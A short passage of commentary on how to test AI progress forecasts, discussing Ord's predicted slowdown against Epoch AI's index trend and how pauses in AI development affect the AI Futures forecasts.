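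Ord's forecast has no numerical threshold, but the recent trend in Epoch AI's index, about 14 points a year, is a reasonable one. If the index keeps rising at that rate in both 2027 and 2028, on tests that are still hard for the best models, the slowdown Ord expects will not have happened. He might still be right that reinforcement learning had become expensive, if AI's help in research had made up the difference. Checking this would require METR-style access to a company's training costs.

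The AI Futures forecasts also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a long halt to AI development would make them impossible to test. The 25 days of pauses at OpenAI in 2026 were too short to do that. Forecasters should say in advance how long a pause must last before their dates no longer apply, and how much a shorter pause would shift those dates.
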